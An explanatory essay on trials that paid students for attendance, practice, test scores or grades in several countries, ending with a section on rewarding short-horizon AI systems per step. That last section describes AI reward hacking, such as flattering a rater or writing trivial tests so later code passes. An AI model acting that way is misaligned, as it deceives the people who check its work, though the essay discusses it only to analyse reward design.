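One result fits the model badly. The offer with the lowest price per task paid the most in total to any student who finished fewer than twenty tasks, so under the model it should have drawn in the most students. Instead, the share of students who finished at least two tasks rose with the price per task. Perhaps these eleven-year-olds noticed the price, which the site displayed prominently, more than the fixed sum. The model assumes that they consider the whole payment.

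### Slow students, not unwilling ones

Half of the students finished no tasks, and another 6 percent finished one. Among the 749 students who finished at least two, the median was 12 tasks, and 4 percent finished all 80.

For a typical student in this group, the burden of an extra 15 minutes of maths a day was equivalent to about $1.11. The burden of half an hour was roughly three times as large, and that of an hour was equivalent to $10.08. Students differed widely in both their willingness to give up time and their speed. Giving up the same amount of time was 25 times as burdensome for a student at the 90th percentile of unwillingness as for one at the 10th. A student at the 90th percentile of time per task needed more than four times as long as one at the 10th.

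The two traits were almost unrelated. Their correlation across all students was −0.11 (0.13) or −0.05 (0.12), depending on which other student characteristics the researchers controlled for. One sixth grader needed about six times as long per task as another but finished 36 tasks to the other's 37, so the two would look like equally good students in a school's records.

Students differed far more in willingness than in speed, but speed was more closely related to how well they did at school. Cotton and colleagues divided the students into thirds by their score on a maths test taken before the trial. Average willingness was similar in each third, but the lowest third took much longer over each task. The test score was about four times as strongly linked to speed as to willingness.

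Black and Hispanic students finished fewer tasks than white and Asian students, but were more likely to call maths their favourite subject (44 percent against 30). As far as the data can show, they were also no less willing to work. They were slower, partly because more of them attended the two less well-off districts. After allowing for family and neighbourhood, students in the poorest district took 0.65 standard deviations longer per task than similar students in the richest, about twice the gap between fifth and sixth graders. The districts had no clear effect on willingness to work. Cotton and colleagues take this as evidence that better schools make students more productive, but there were only three districts and students were not randomly assigned to them, so other differences between the communities could be responsible.

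The researchers considered whether their measure of motivation only showed how much time students had left for extra maths after homework. If so, students who spent longer on regular schoolwork should have seemed less willing, but they didn't. Students with more interest in learning for its own sake were more willing to work for the money, and so were those who cared more about rewards. The finding about interest in learning agrees with the more tentative result for keen readers in the summer trial, and is evidence against the worry that pay and interest in the work conflict.

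A more important weakness is that the result for the whole sample relies on an assumption about how students' traits are distributed. Half of the students did nothing, so the researchers had no times for them and inferred their traits from their background and this assumption.

The other weakness is in how the model measures speed. It assumes that students give a task their full attention while working on it, so a boy who daydreams in front of the screen counts as unproductive, not unmotivated. In India, most of the gain from paying for practice seemed to come from children concentrating harder in the same amount of time. If pay can do that, part of what Cotton and colleagues call low productivity is low effort, which a reward might change. Slowness at maths problems must also partly reflect not knowing much maths, which helps explain why slower students had lower scores on a test drawn from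 the same kinds of problems. The differences in speed are real, but they don't prove that the slow students couldn't have worked faster.

### What the payer gets for the money

Paying for inputs assumes that the extra time students put in will produce learning. The website trial casts doubt on that, at least for many of the students schools most want to help.

If a school pays by the hour, the fast girl and the slow girl in the example earn the same wage and, if equally willing, work the same hours, but the fast girl finishes twelve tasks an hour and the slow girl three. Cotton and colleagues found that skill gains came mainly from finishing tasks, and that time mattered much less. They also found that faster students tended to learn more from the same number of tasks. The school would therefore pay the slow girl a full wage for hours that teach her little. This is a milder form of what happened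 with Houston's weakest students, who did more paid practice without improving at maths.

If the school pays by the task, it stops paying for hours that produce nothing, but the slow girl earns only a quarter as much per hour as the fast girl. She does less, the fast girl does more, and the gap between them grows. Paying slow students more per task would narrow the gap, but the school would need to know who was slow, and students would have a reason to seem slow. A single price for everyone is also expensive. According to Cotton and colleagues, a price high enough to move the least willing students would also pay for a lot of extra work by those who were already willing.

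The gap grew during the trial. Over about three weeks, white and Asian students improved by 2.2 questions on a 36-question maths test, black students by 0.9 and Hispanic students by 0.5. Without an unpaid group, we can't tell how much of this came from the payments. Students who finished at least two tasks improved by 2.7 questions and the rest by 0.5, but the first group had chosen to take part, so the difference isn't a reliable estimate of the effect of practice.

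Some of the evidence is more favourable to paying slow students. In India, weaker and stronger children gained about equally from input pay, perhaps because they all worked through the same few topics with worked answers to hand. Cotton and colleagues also found that students who already know more find it harder to raise their scores by a given amount, which should favour weaker students who finish the work. The abstract of the 2026 article reports a feedback loop between study and productivity, in which practice makes later practice more productive, so a slow student who is paid to keep going might speed up. Ten days is a short time to test this, and the trial didn't follow the students after the payments ended.

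Cotton and colleagues conclude that offering rewards, or telling students what education is worth, often addresses the wrong obstacle. A student who is willing but slow would get more done in each hour with better teaching or help with homework. Pay might then be worth adding, since the same payment per task would amount to a higher hourly wage.

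## Ahmedabad and other places that rewarded attendance

On Cotton and colleagues' maths website, students learned more by finishing tasks than by putting in time. Attendance is a cruder measure than either, because it shows only that a student was in the room. But it is attractive to reward because it is the easiest input to count, since teachers already take a register. A programme in Washington paid students for attendance and four other measures. Trials in India, Mozambique and the United States rewarded attendance alone.

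### Two pencils and an eraser

*Unintended Consequences of Rewards for Student Attendance* (Visaria, Dehejia and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial with Gyan Shala, which runs free one-room classes in the slums of Ahmedabad, in western India. On an ordinary day about a quarter of the children were absent. Gyan Shala's administrators put much of this down to truancy, with children staying away to play or because a sibling at another school had the day off.

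The trial ran in 68 third-grade classes during the 2011–12 school year. The researchers followed about twelve randomly chosen children, aged about nine, in each class, 799 in all. In mid-December, supervisors in randomly chosen classes offered two pencils and an animal-shaped eraser to every child who attended more than 85 percent of the next 39 school days. The supervisors told the class that children who miss school find later lessons harder, and they put up a wall chart where the teacher marked each child's attendance daily. Teachers in the other classes filled in a similar chart but kept it private.

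This was a threshold reward, which a child received in full or not at all. A child had to come on 34 of the 39 days, so after a sixth absence the scheme gave the child no reason to turn up. A child who would normally come on 31 days needed three more, while one who would normally come on 20 needed fourteen more and would get nothing for managing ten.

Visaria and colleagues considered the target reasonable because the average child without the offer attended 78 percent of days. But among children who were absent on the researchers' first visit, in August, the average without the offer was 68 percent, seven or eight days short of the target.

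Investigators checked attendance on six unannounced visits: three before the scheme, one during it, and two afterwards, at about one and two months. They came at least an hour after lessons began and counted any child who arrived after they did as absent, since the children lived nearby and a teacher could have sent for those who were missing.

### Attendance during the scheme and after it

The offer raised attendance by 7.4 percentage points (standard error 3.4) while it lasted. Visaria and colleagues convert this to 3.9 extra days per child, but 7.4 percent of 39 days is 2.9. They seem to have used the relative increase of 9.9 percent instead. The teachers' daily charts show a smaller gap, 82.5 percent against 78.5, or about a day and a half. After the scheme ended, the average effect was close to zero.

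The main finding comes from splitting the children by whether they were present on the first visit. One visit identifies poor attenders only roughly, since a child home with a cold that day counts as one, but the two groups did differ later. The table shows the percentage present.

| | Absent in August, no offer | Absent in August, offer | Present in August, no offer | Present in August, offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
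| Two visits before the scheme, averaged | 66.2 | 76.8 | 82.2 | 80.0 |
| During the scheme | 68.5 | 88.4 | 86.1 | 90.6 |
| One month after | 63.0 | 75.8 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Two months after | 68.5 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 75.6 |

Visaria and colleagues compare children's attendance with their own attendance before the scheme. By this measure, the 596 children who were present in August attended 6.7 percentage points more (3.4) during the scheme and no less afterwards. The 203 who were absent in August attended 9.3 points more (6.9) during the scheme, a larger but uncertain estimate. Two months after the scheme ended, they were 13.9 points (6.8) less likely to be in school than similar children who had never had the offer.

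Only 3 points of that last figure come from the final visit, when attendance was 65.3 percent among the poor attenders who got the offer and 68.5 percent among those who did not. The other 11 points come from before the scheme, when the children who would later get the offer were attending much more often than the rest. Subtracting that earlier gap is right if it was a lasting difference between the children, and in that case the offer did real damage. But if the gap was partly luck on two visits, some of the fall would have happened anyway. With about a hundred children in each group, it is hard to know which.

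### Scores, interest and confidence

The test score comparison doesn't have this problem, because it was made at the end of the year and adjusts for children's results in the previous year's exam. About three weeks after the last visit, an outside testing service gave the children a maths and science test, with no reward for their scores. Among children absent in August, those who had received the offer scored 0.586σ lower than those who hadn't (standard error 0.235). The gap was 0.483σ in maths and 0.594σ in science. Among the other children, those who had received the offer scored only 0.055σ higher (standard error 0.216).

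The poor attenders did as well as their counterparts on simple questions and worse on harder ones. In maths they scored 0.475σ (0.210) lower on intermediate questions and 0.567σ (0.231) lower on complex ones.

A loss of 0.586σ is about as large as the gain from paying for practice in Hirshleifer's trial. A few missed days could not cause a loss that large, so either these children also did less in class or gave up on hard questions, or the estimate is too large. A loss between roughly 0.1σ and 1σ would fit the data. It is also unclear which children are in the comparison, because Visaria and colleagues report having attendance records for only 308 of the 584 children with test scores, yet their split by August attendance covers 571. They write that the results are similar for the 308.

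The children also answered questions about school, rating subjects by picking from drawn faces that ran from very sad to very happy. The evidence that poor attenders lost interest is weak. Their liking for maths fell by a statistically insignificant 0.16 points (0.21) compared with similar children who had no offer. The drop was large, at 0.92 points (0.37), only among the 60 children who were absent on both the first and the last visit, and the offer may have affected who was absent on the last one. Their liking for science showed no clear change.

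The evidence for a loss of confidence is stronger. Researchers described a child attempting a difficult sum and asked how many stars, from one to five, the child would earn. Poor attenders who had been offered the reward predicted about 0.3 fewer stars than those who had not, and they were less likely to believe they could learn to solve a crossword.

### Lost interest or discouragement

Visaria and colleagues suggest that the results reflect crowding out: attaching a prize to attendance made school less enjoyable in itself, so once the prize was gone, children had less reason to come than before it was offered. In a later summary, *Should students be rewarded for attending school regularly?* (Chao, Dehejia and colleagues, 2019), the same four researchers offer a reason why only some children were affected. If children come to school only when their interest is above a certain level, a keen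 child who loses some interest may still come, but one who was only just willing will stop. Averaging across both kinds of children could hide this effect, which might be why Fryer's surveys in three American cities found no fall in enjoyment.

The rival explanation is that failing to reach the target discouraged the children. More than half of the poor attenders who were offered the reward missed the target, and their absences were displayed on the classroom wall. Two months later, the offer had lowered attendance by 16.8 points among poor attenders who missed the target (p = 0.059), but attendance had not fallen significantly among those who met it.

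I find the second explanation more convincing. If the prize had made children less interested in school for its own sake, the winners should have lost interest too. I would also expect a child who has tried and failed to lose confidence, and the older Houston paper suggested something similar about children who practised a lot and still did badly. But meeting the target was not random. A poor attender who falls short despite the offer may be having a harder year than one who falls short without it, and that could account for part of the gap.

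Visaria and colleagues accept that discouragement may have played a part. The scheme also combined the prize with a lecture and a public chart, so the study can't isolate the effect of the pencils and eraser. The researchers followed the children only until the end of the school year, so the harm may have been temporary.

### Girls in Mozambique

*Incentivizing School Attendance in the Presence of Parent-Child Information Frictions* (2023), by de Walque and Valente, reports better results from Manica province in Mozambique. The trial covered girls, most of them about twelve or thirteen, in the last two grades of 173 primary schools during the 2016 school year. The researchers randomly divided the schools into four groups. In the first, parents received a weekly report on their daughter's attendance. In the second, parents received cash for her attendance, and in the third, the girls received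 vouchers for it. The fourth group received none of these. Survey staff made unannounced checks throughout the year.

The table shows the effects, with standard errors in brackets. Maths scores ranged from 0, for a girl who couldn't recognise a single-digit number, to 4, for one who could do division with remainders.

| | Schools | Attendance (65% with no scheme) | Maths score (average 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
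| Weekly report to parents | 41 | +4.3 points (2.3) | +0.18 (0.09) |
| Cash for parents | 44 | +5.6 points (2.3) | +0.02 (0.09) |
| Vouchers for girls | 44 | +7.8 points (2.3) | +0.20 (0.09) |

Vouchers for girls added about one day of school in every thirteen and raised maths scores by a little under 0.2σ. The difference in attendance between vouchers for girls and cash for parents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32), so de Walque and Valente claim only that paying the girls worked at least as well as paying their parents.

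Cash for parents brought girls to school at least as often as the weekly reports did, but it didn't raise their maths scores. When the researchers analysed the girls individually, the difference in maths between cash and vouchers was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Girls who came because their parents were earning money may have paid less attention than girls who were earning something themselves, though the trial didn't measure this. The trial was also too small to reliably detect maths gains below about 0.34 points.

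De Walque and Valente had reason to think that girls might respond to incentives better than parents. In group interviews before the trial, several parents described one daughter who never missed school and another who always had an excuse. One girl said that others spent the morning talking to boys in the street, then wrote fake corrections in their notebooks to show at home. Parents who can't see whether their daughters attend can't do much in response to a cash incentive, but a girl always knows whether she went. The girls and parents also said that some girls stayed away because they lacked soap or decent clothes, which vouchers could help with. There is no clear sign in the data that parents cut their own spending on the girls who got vouchers.

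Weekly reports raised attendance almost as much as cash and cost less. According to a World Bank blog post on the trial, five earlier studies in Santiago, São Paulo, Philadelphia and Los Angeles gave parents better information about attendance or other signs of effort. The information raised attendance in all five studies and test scores in three.

The vouchers worked about equally well in schools with many poor girls, older girls or girls who lived far away, as far as the data can show. But de Walque and Valente did not compare girls who had attended often before with girls who had not, the comparison that mattered in Ahmedabad. All the checks took place during the school year of the scheme, so they can't show whether attendance fell once the rewards stopped.

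### Awards for perfect attendance in the United States

Many American schools give certificates for good attendance. In *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, Robinson, Gallus and colleagues (2021) tested such awards, which had no monetary value, on 15,329 students in grades six to twelve (aged about eleven to eighteen) in fourteen West Coast school districts. They randomly assigned students to three groups. The first was told in advance that they could earn an award for perfect attendance, the second got a surprise award for past perfect attendance, and the third got nothing. The researchers sent the letters about the awards to students' homes so that classmates wouldn't tease them for trying too hard.

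The researchers had registered a prediction that both kinds of award would help. On average, the promised award made no difference while it was on offer, and students attended less once it ended. The surprise award lowered attendance, especially among students who were doing badly at school. According to the education website Edutopia, absences rose by 8 percent in the month after students received it. The increase is small in absolute terms, since a student who would otherwise have missed one day that month would have missed 1.08.

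In a survey of 307 educators, only 2 percent of teachers and 2 percent of district leaders predicted that a surprise award would lower students' attendance, as it did.

Follow-up survey experiments by Robinson and colleagues suggest that the awards sent the wrong message. A student who gets a prize for never missing a day may conclude that most students miss days, that the school doesn't mind, and that a day off is now fair. This differs from discouragement, because the students who attended less had earned the award. It also differs from what happened in Ahmedabad, where students with poor attendance who won the prize kept coming.

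Two findings from this trial do agree with others. Only younger students responded to the promised award, though the researchers noticed this after seeing the data. Attendance also fell after the promised award ended. That result was exploratory too, but it makes the similar finding from Ahmedabad more believable.

Robinson and colleagues cite other studies with mixed results. In an experiment with 302 students, those who could earn a symbolic award for attending out-of-school tutoring attended 42.5 percent more hours than the control group. In another study, a workplace attendance award helped poor attenders in the short run but discouraged employees whose attendance had been excellent, the reverse of the Ahmedabad result.

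### What an attendance reward pays for

How much a child learns from an extra day at school depends on the teaching and the child's attention, and a reward for attendance affects neither. In Mozambique, three schemes produced similar gains in attendance, but maths improved under only two of them. In Ahmedabad, good attenders came on more days during the scheme but did no better on the test, although two or three extra days would be too few to produce a detectable gain. These results support Allan and Fryer's suspicion that attendance alone may be the wrong input to pay for.

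The threshold creates another problem. According to the teachers' charts in Ahmedabad, 57 percent of the children offered a prize met the target, but so did 48 percent of those who weren't. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about five in six prizes went to children who would have qualified anyway. The children Gyan Shala most wanted to reach were the furthest from the target, so they were the least likely to get a prize.

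Paying a small amount for each day attended would give every child a reason to come tomorrow, however many days they had already missed. But the school would pay for about thirty days that the average child attends anyway to get two or three more. Chao and colleagues suggest setting each child a target based on their own past attendance, so that a poor attender could win by improving a little. They add that this would be harder to run and that children might find it confusing or unfair. A good attender could miss a demanding target and get nothing, while a classmate who came less often won a prize. If the school repeated the scheme every year, children would also have a reason to attend less beforehand to get easier targets.

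## Programmes that paid for test scores and grades

A school that pays for test scores doesn't reward children just for attending, which they may do without learning more. Programmes in Kenya, Mexico and Ohio raised scores, at least on the tests that carried the reward, and by as much as Washington's mixture of payments did. The usual evidence against paying for scores comes from New York and Chicago, where Fryer's payments for tests and grades did not raise results on unpaid tests.

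### A scholarship for Kenyan girls

Kremer, Miguel and Thornton (2009), in *Incentives to Learn*, studied a scholarship for sixth-grade girls in Busia and Teso, two neighbouring rural districts in Kenya. A Dutch charity offered it in 64 primary schools, picked at random from 127. In each district, the girls who scored in the top 15 percent on the year-end exams won it. In each of the next two years, the charity paid $6.40 to a winner's school for her fees and $12.80 to her family for school supplies. The award totalled about $38, roughly a tenth of Kenya's annual income per person.

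In the year they competed, girls in the scholarship schools scored 0.19σ (standard error 0.11) higher than girls in the other schools, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among schools that stayed in the study and had earlier results to adjust for, the gain was smaller but more precisely estimated, at 0.15σ (0.06).

Nearly all of the effect came from Busia. In June 2001, lightning killed seven pupils at a Teso school where the charity was running a different project. Some local people blamed the charity, and several schools withdrew. That year, only 62 percent of girls in Teso's scholarship schools took the exam, compared with 76 percent in its other schools. The effect in Teso could be anywhere from −0.17σ to 0.23σ, depending on what one assumes about the girls who didn't take it.

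The first group of girls took exams again a year later, when they could no longer win anything. In Busia they were still 0.24σ (0.09) ahead, which suggests they had learned more and hadn't just crammed or tried harder on the day. However, younger girls in the same schools were competing that year, so their teachers still had a reason to make an effort.

Much of the gain may have come from teachers. In Busia their attendance rose by 7 percentage points (2.4), which cut their absences by about half. One teacher said that parents had started asking teachers to work hard so that their daughters could win. Boys there, who couldn't win, also seem to have gained 0.15σ (0.09). The girls reported no more homework, coaching or textbook use than girls in other schools. Kremer and colleagues calculate that better teacher attendance could account for nearly half of the girls' gain in Busia and all of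 the boys'.

Girls who started in the top quarter had a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, which went to the top 15 percent, and had an estimated gain of 0.00σ (standard error 0.13). Girls in the bottom half had a chance of 5 percent or less and gained about 0.12σ, though these estimates are imprecise. Such a prize should mainly motivate girls near the cut-off, so this pattern fits the idea that the reward worked partly through teachers and classmates. The result may therefore be a poor guide to how a child working alone would respond.

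### Maths scores in Mexican high schools

Behrman, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers*, tested much larger payments over three years from 2008 in 88 Mexican high schools with over 40,000 students. Twenty randomly chosen schools paid students for their scores on an end-of-year maths test, and another twenty paid only the maths teachers. A third group of twenty schools paid students, all teachers and school heads, partly for how well their classmates or colleagues did. The other 28 schools paid nobody.

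The payment depended on where a student started and finished on a scale of four levels. A tenth grader who began at the bottom earned 4,000 pesos (about $360) for moving up one level, 9,000 for two and 15,000 for three. Hardly anyone would have reached the top two levels with ordinary cut-offs, so the researchers lowered the cut-offs to keep students from giving up.

The schedule could reward students for deliberately scoring low. A student who expected to reach the second level in both tenth and eleventh grade would earn 2,500 pesos by doing so, but 4,000 by staying at the bottom in the first year. The researchers accepted this because students couldn't be sure of their later scores.

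The table follows the students who entered tenth grade in 2008. The figures are in σ and allow for copying.

| Who earned money | Tenth grade | Eleventh grade | Twelfth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Maths teachers | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Students, teachers and school heads | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The effects in the first and third rows are statistically significant in every year, and those in the second row never are.

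Copying was a problem even though outside officials supervised the tests and took away every copy of them. An independent analyst looked for pairs of students whose answers matched too closely to be a coincidence. In the unpaid schools, at most 2 to 6 percent of students had copied. Where students earned money, the figure reached 20 to 24 percent in the worst year. Prendergast warned that paying for output works badly when people can fake it, as these students could. Behrman and colleagues replaced the copiers' scores with predictions from their earlier results, which lowered the estimated gains but left them substantial.

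Another worry is that students in the unpaid schools had little reason to try on this test. To allow for this, Behrman and colleagues assumed that the whole first-year gain from paying students was test-day effort and subtracted it from the third-year gain. That left a gain of 0.12σ to 0.15σ in each grade. If all the gains from paying students alone were test-day effort, that scheme is left with no gain and the combined one with 0.17σ to 0.34σ. Students in the unpaid schools got about the same share of questions right each year, which fits the first assumption better.

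The most awkward result comes from an unpaid national maths test that twelfth graders took in the third year, a few months before the paid one. Students in the schools that paid only students scored 0.19σ (0.09) lower on it than students in the unpaid schools. Students in the combined scheme scored 0.18σ (0.14) higher, which could be chance.

The gain from paying students alone did not carry over to the one unpaid test, a national test of general competence. One possible reason is that the paid test covered very different material, since it followed the school curriculum, including calculus and statistics. Students may also have saved their effort for the paid test. Either way, the gain is weaker evidence of learning than it appears in the table.

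### Ohio, and what the successes share

From 2004, the school district of Coshocton, Ohio, paid children in third to sixth grade for success on standardised tests, with eligibility decided at random. *Paying to Learn* (Bettinger, 2010) found that maths scores rose by about 0.15σ, while reading, science and social science scores didn't improve. According to J-PAL's *The Effect of Financial Incentives on Elementary School Test Scores*, the trial covered 2,842 students in four schools. Children were paid for their results on the same maths test that showed the gain, so extra effort on the day of the test could explain some of it.

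No trial varied the likely features one at a time, so any explanation of what these programmes had that New York's and Chicago's lacked is conjecture. The size of the reward is one candidate, since the Kenyan and Mexican payments were large for the families receiving them. But in dollars, the average tenth grader in Mexico's combined scheme earned only about $270 for their own second-year score, not much more than New York's seventh graders. Chicago's students earned far more, and their scores on unpaid tests didn't rise.

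The type of test may matter more. Students in Kenya and Mexico took a yearly exam on what their school had taught them, whereas New York's computer tests could include material the class hadn't reached. In Mexico, tenth graders gained 0.17σ in the programme's first year, 0.29σ in its second and 0.32σ in its third. Behrman and colleagues attributed some of this growth to students and teachers learning what the test was like.

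Offering the reward to a whole school may also help. Kremer and colleagues describe two pilots in Israel that paid students for passing their school-leaving exams. Pass rates rose by 6 to 8 percentage points when entire schools got the offer, but did not change significantly when only some students in each school did. Kremer and colleagues suggest that classmates without the offer may have benefited too, which would hide the effect. But Fryer's trials also offered rewards to whole schools, so this can't fully explain the results.

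Part of the contrast may reflect how researchers measured success. The main gains in Kenya, Mexico and Ohio are on the rewarded tests, while Fryer judged his schemes by unrewarded ones. But this doesn't explain the New York result, because scores on the rewarded tests didn't rise there either.

### Cash for grades at university

Trials have not shown that university students benefit more than schoolchildren from pay for results, although they have more freedom in how they study and more experience of what works. In *Lead Them to Water and Pay Them to Drink*, Angrist, Lang and Oreopoulos (2006) tested support services and cash incentives for first-year students in Canada. Kremer and colleagues report that the early results showed no overall gain in exam scores, but some evidence of gains among women.

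Campos-Mercade, Thiemann and Wengström (2025), in *Performance Incentives in Education*, found that payments for grades did harm. They studied 425 students in a seven-week macroeconomics course at Lund University in Sweden. The students had just finished a similar microeconomics course, which gave the researchers a good measure of their ability. About 40 percent of the students got no offer, and the rest got one of three. The table shows each offer's effect on total course marks, compared with no offer.

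| Offer | Students | Effect on marks |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 kronor ($440) for an A | 62 | −0.30σ (0.14) |
| 2,000 kronor ($220) for a C or better | 60 | −0.17σ (0.12) |
| The student's choice of these two | 130 | −0.17σ (0.10) |
| All three together | 252 | −0.20σ (0.09) |

The loss was entirely in the exam, since homework marks didn't fall. A loss of interest in the work is an unlikely explanation, because the students who received the offer didn't report less interest in the course, and they studied about two hours more than the others in the first week after it.

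Campos-Mercade and colleagues think the problem was that the goals didn't suit the students. Only about one in twenty got an A in the course, but offering money for an A raised the share aiming for one by more than 50 percentage points. The offer lowered marks by 0.38σ (0.18) among students who had earned a C or lower in microeconomics, and its effect was close to zero among those with an A or B. Students who got an offer other than the one they would have chosen also scored 0.36σ (0.14) below the unpaid group.

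The researchers suggest that a student who had been content to aim for a C might start aiming for an A, realise during the exam that it was out of reach, and become discouraged. They didn't observe this in the trial, and other explanations are possible. The estimates also become smaller and less certain with fewer adjustments for students' backgrounds. Only seven of the 425 students expected the offer for an A to lower their grade.

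In a Dutch trial that Campos-Mercade and colleagues cite, a bonus for passing the first year of university similarly helped strong students and harmed weak ones. Like the attendance prize in Ahmedabad, these bonuses pay nothing for a near miss. A fixed payment for every mark would avoid this.

### Money, learning aids, or both

Seo (2020), in *Disinterested, Lost, or Both?*, tested payment per mark in Tanzania, where fewer than one in five high school students pass the national maths exam. The trial followed 6,201 students in 170 rural schools for three years from 2016. It was designed to distinguish students who didn't care enough to study from students who couldn't follow the lessons.

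Students at some schools earned money for each mark on a yearly maths test. From the second year they earned $0.50 a mark, or $50 for a perfect score. Other schools got learning aids, including solar power, maths videos and textbooks with chapter summaries in Swahili. A third group of schools had both the payments and the aids, and a fourth had neither.

In the second year, money alone raised scores by 0.05σ and the aids alone by 0.09σ, and neither gain was statistically significant. Together they raised scores by 0.33σ, which is 0.19σ more than the sum of their separate effects. In the third year, students who got both studied maths for 2.3 extra hours a week, on top of about six.

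In Hirshleifer's formula, the incentive from test pay depends on how many marks extra work adds, which suggests why pay and better books might work together. If a student can't understand the textbook, an extra hour of study adds almost nothing, and doubling the pay per mark hardly helps. Better books make the hour more productive, but the student still needs a reason to spend it studying. Seo adds that getting started takes extra effort, which a small reward may not justify.

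Students who began just below the top fifth gained the most from the combination, while the bottom two-fifths gained nothing extra. The weakest students may have been too far behind to benefit from these books, or may have seen no realistic chance of passing.

This is the most direct test of whether pay for results needs other help, but it is far from conclusive. Seo says the trial was too small to reliably establish the extra 0.19σ, and the draft is marked as work in progress. About a third of the students missed the paid tests in the second and third years, and turnout was higher at the schools that offered money.

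The gain also vanished on the national exam, which the students took a month after the third paid test. The effect of the combined offer fell to 0.02σ, although the two tests covered almost the same topics. Seo attributes about 40 percent of the difference to the national exam's broad grades, which hide small improvements, and another 40 percent to gains lost during that month. The rest came from unpaid students catching up, perhaps because they tried harder on an exam that mattered to them.

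The Mexican results point in the same direction. In the third year, paying students raised scores by 0.23σ and paying teachers by 0.04σ, but paying everyone raised them by 0.57σ. Behrman and colleagues show that this could happen if good teaching does little for students who aren't trying. However, the combined scheme also included rewards for classmates' results and payments to school heads, so it wasn't just the sum of the other two.

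### Trying harder and knowing more

To isolate effort on the day of a test, Levitt and colleagues told students about a reward just before a low-stakes test, when it was too late to study. Students who beat their previous score could earn up to $20 in cash or, in some groups, a trophy. Scores rose substantially when students knew they would get the reward straight after the test.

The students can't have learned any maths or reading in those few minutes, so their usual scores must have understated what they knew. Extra effort during the test may also explain why India's output classes gained more on the paid test than on the unpaid one. But an unpaid test can understate learning if students who are used to being paid stop trying when there is no reward, which may have happened on Mexico's national test.

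The Tanzanian trial partly avoids this problem. Students in the money-only schools and the combined schools could earn the same amount per mark, so they had the same reason to concentrate on the test day. The combined group still did much better than the money-only group, which suggests that most of its advantage came from preparation.

Levitt and colleagues found that rewards paid a month after the test had no effect, whereas present bias alone would predict a smaller effect. If a student values later money at half its face value, as the girl in the arithmetic example does, a delayed $20 reward should motivate her as much as an immediate $10. For the delayed reward to have no effect, students must have valued later money even less, needed more than $10 to try harder, or doubted that the money would come.

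Students may doubt an offer of payment when strangers announce it minutes before a test. Doubt may also have mattered in Tanzania, where the first year's payments had no clear effect on scores. Seo suggests that some students didn't believe the offer until they had seen somebody get paid, though the evidence for this is mixed.

Rewards can work even after a long delay, however. Girls in Kenya worked towards a scholarship that paid out over the following two years, and Mexican students studied for a test at the end of the year. These rewards may have worked because they were larger and because parents and teachers could keep reminding students about them. Even if a student values later money at half its face value, a prize of several hundred dollars is still worth something, while a small one may not be worth the effort. No trial has varied both the size of a reward and its delay over a full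 school year, so this explanation is untested.

### Goals for practice and goals for grades

Clark, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Using Goals to Motivate College Students*, tested goals for work and goals for results without paying students for either. In one experiment, they asked university students to set a goal for their grade in a course, which had no detectable effect on performance. In another, they asked students to set a goal for how many online practice tests they would complete. This led students to complete more of the tests, and their course results improved.

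This seems to support rewarding the work, and it fits the Lund results, in which paying for grades backfired. Campos-Mercade and colleagues point out that students can control how many tasks they do, whereas a grade also depends on luck. A student aiming to complete ten practice tests knows what to do next, but one aiming for a B still has to work out how to get it.

But the two goals were tested in separate experiments, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one between Dallas and New York. Differences in the students, exams or teaching could also explain why only one goal worked.

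Chance could also explain why one goal appears to work and the other doesn't. Suppose one goal raises marks by 0.10σ and the other by 0.02σ, each with a standard error of 0.04σ. The first effect is significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is 0.08σ with a standard error of about 0.06σ, which could easily be chance. A single experiment that randomly assigned students in the same course to one goal, the other or neither would test the difference directly and remove the other explanations, though it would still need enough students to detect a small gap.

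## Short-horizon AI rewarded for steps an overseer approves

A short-horizon AI system gives no weight to later reward, however large. Some safety researchers want this apparent defect because such a system has no reason to use a step now to make later reward easier to get.

Their worry is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. Some reward hacks take a single step, such as flattering the user who rates the answer, but others take several. Suppose a system writes the tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns reward when the program passes. Writing trivial tests earns no reward at the time, but it makes the second step easy. Filan (2025), who interviewed the AI safety researcher David Lindner for a podcast, calls such early steps investments in reward hacking. Training on the total reward teaches a system to make these investments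 when they raise that total, while training on the current step's reward alone doesn't.

A short horizon removes an AI's reason to set up a trick, but it also removes the reason for useful preparation, such as looking up a fact or reading a file before editing it, because the benefits of both come later.

### Answering now or looking first

Suppose a system has two steps to deal with a customer's questions about a bill. It can answer from what it already has, which earns a reward of 1 at each step because the answers are only partly right. Or it can spend the first step looking up the account records, which earns 0, and then give a full answer that earns 4. Looking up the records first earns 4 in total, compared with 2 for answering straight away. A short-horizon system compares only the first-step rewards, 0 and 1, so it answers straight away.

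A bonus above 1 for looking things up, say 1.2, changes the AI's choice. The bonus only steers the training and is worth nothing to the customer, so it doesn't count in the total.

In a second task, the records contain little useful information, and answering after checking them earns only 1.5. The bonus for checking is still 1.2 and answering right away still earns 1, so the system checks the records again. This time, doing so lowers the total from 2 to 1.5.

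| | Reward now | Reward next | Total | Pay for the first step with a bonus of 1.2 | Pay for the first step with later value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, answer now | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Task 1, look first | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Task 2, answer now | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Task 2, look first | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The bonus leads to a wrong choice because it is the same in both tasks, even though the information is worth more in the first. Looking first gives up 1 of immediate reward in each task, but it raises later reward by 3 in the first and only 0.5 in the second. Bonuses of 3 and 0.5 would have led to the right choice in both tasks.

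The last column of the table follows the general rule, which is to pay for each step

r + γ·V(s′)

Here r is the reward for the current step, and s′ is the state it leads to, including whatever the system now knows. V(s′) is the most reward the system can still expect to get from there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the designer gives to later reward, and in the example it is 1. The sum is the most the system can expect to get in total if it takes that step. A system rewarded with this sum therefore makes the best choice for the whole task by taking the step with the highest reward each time, which programmers call a greedy choice. Whoever supplies V has already looked ahead, much as a school does when it pays a child for practice.

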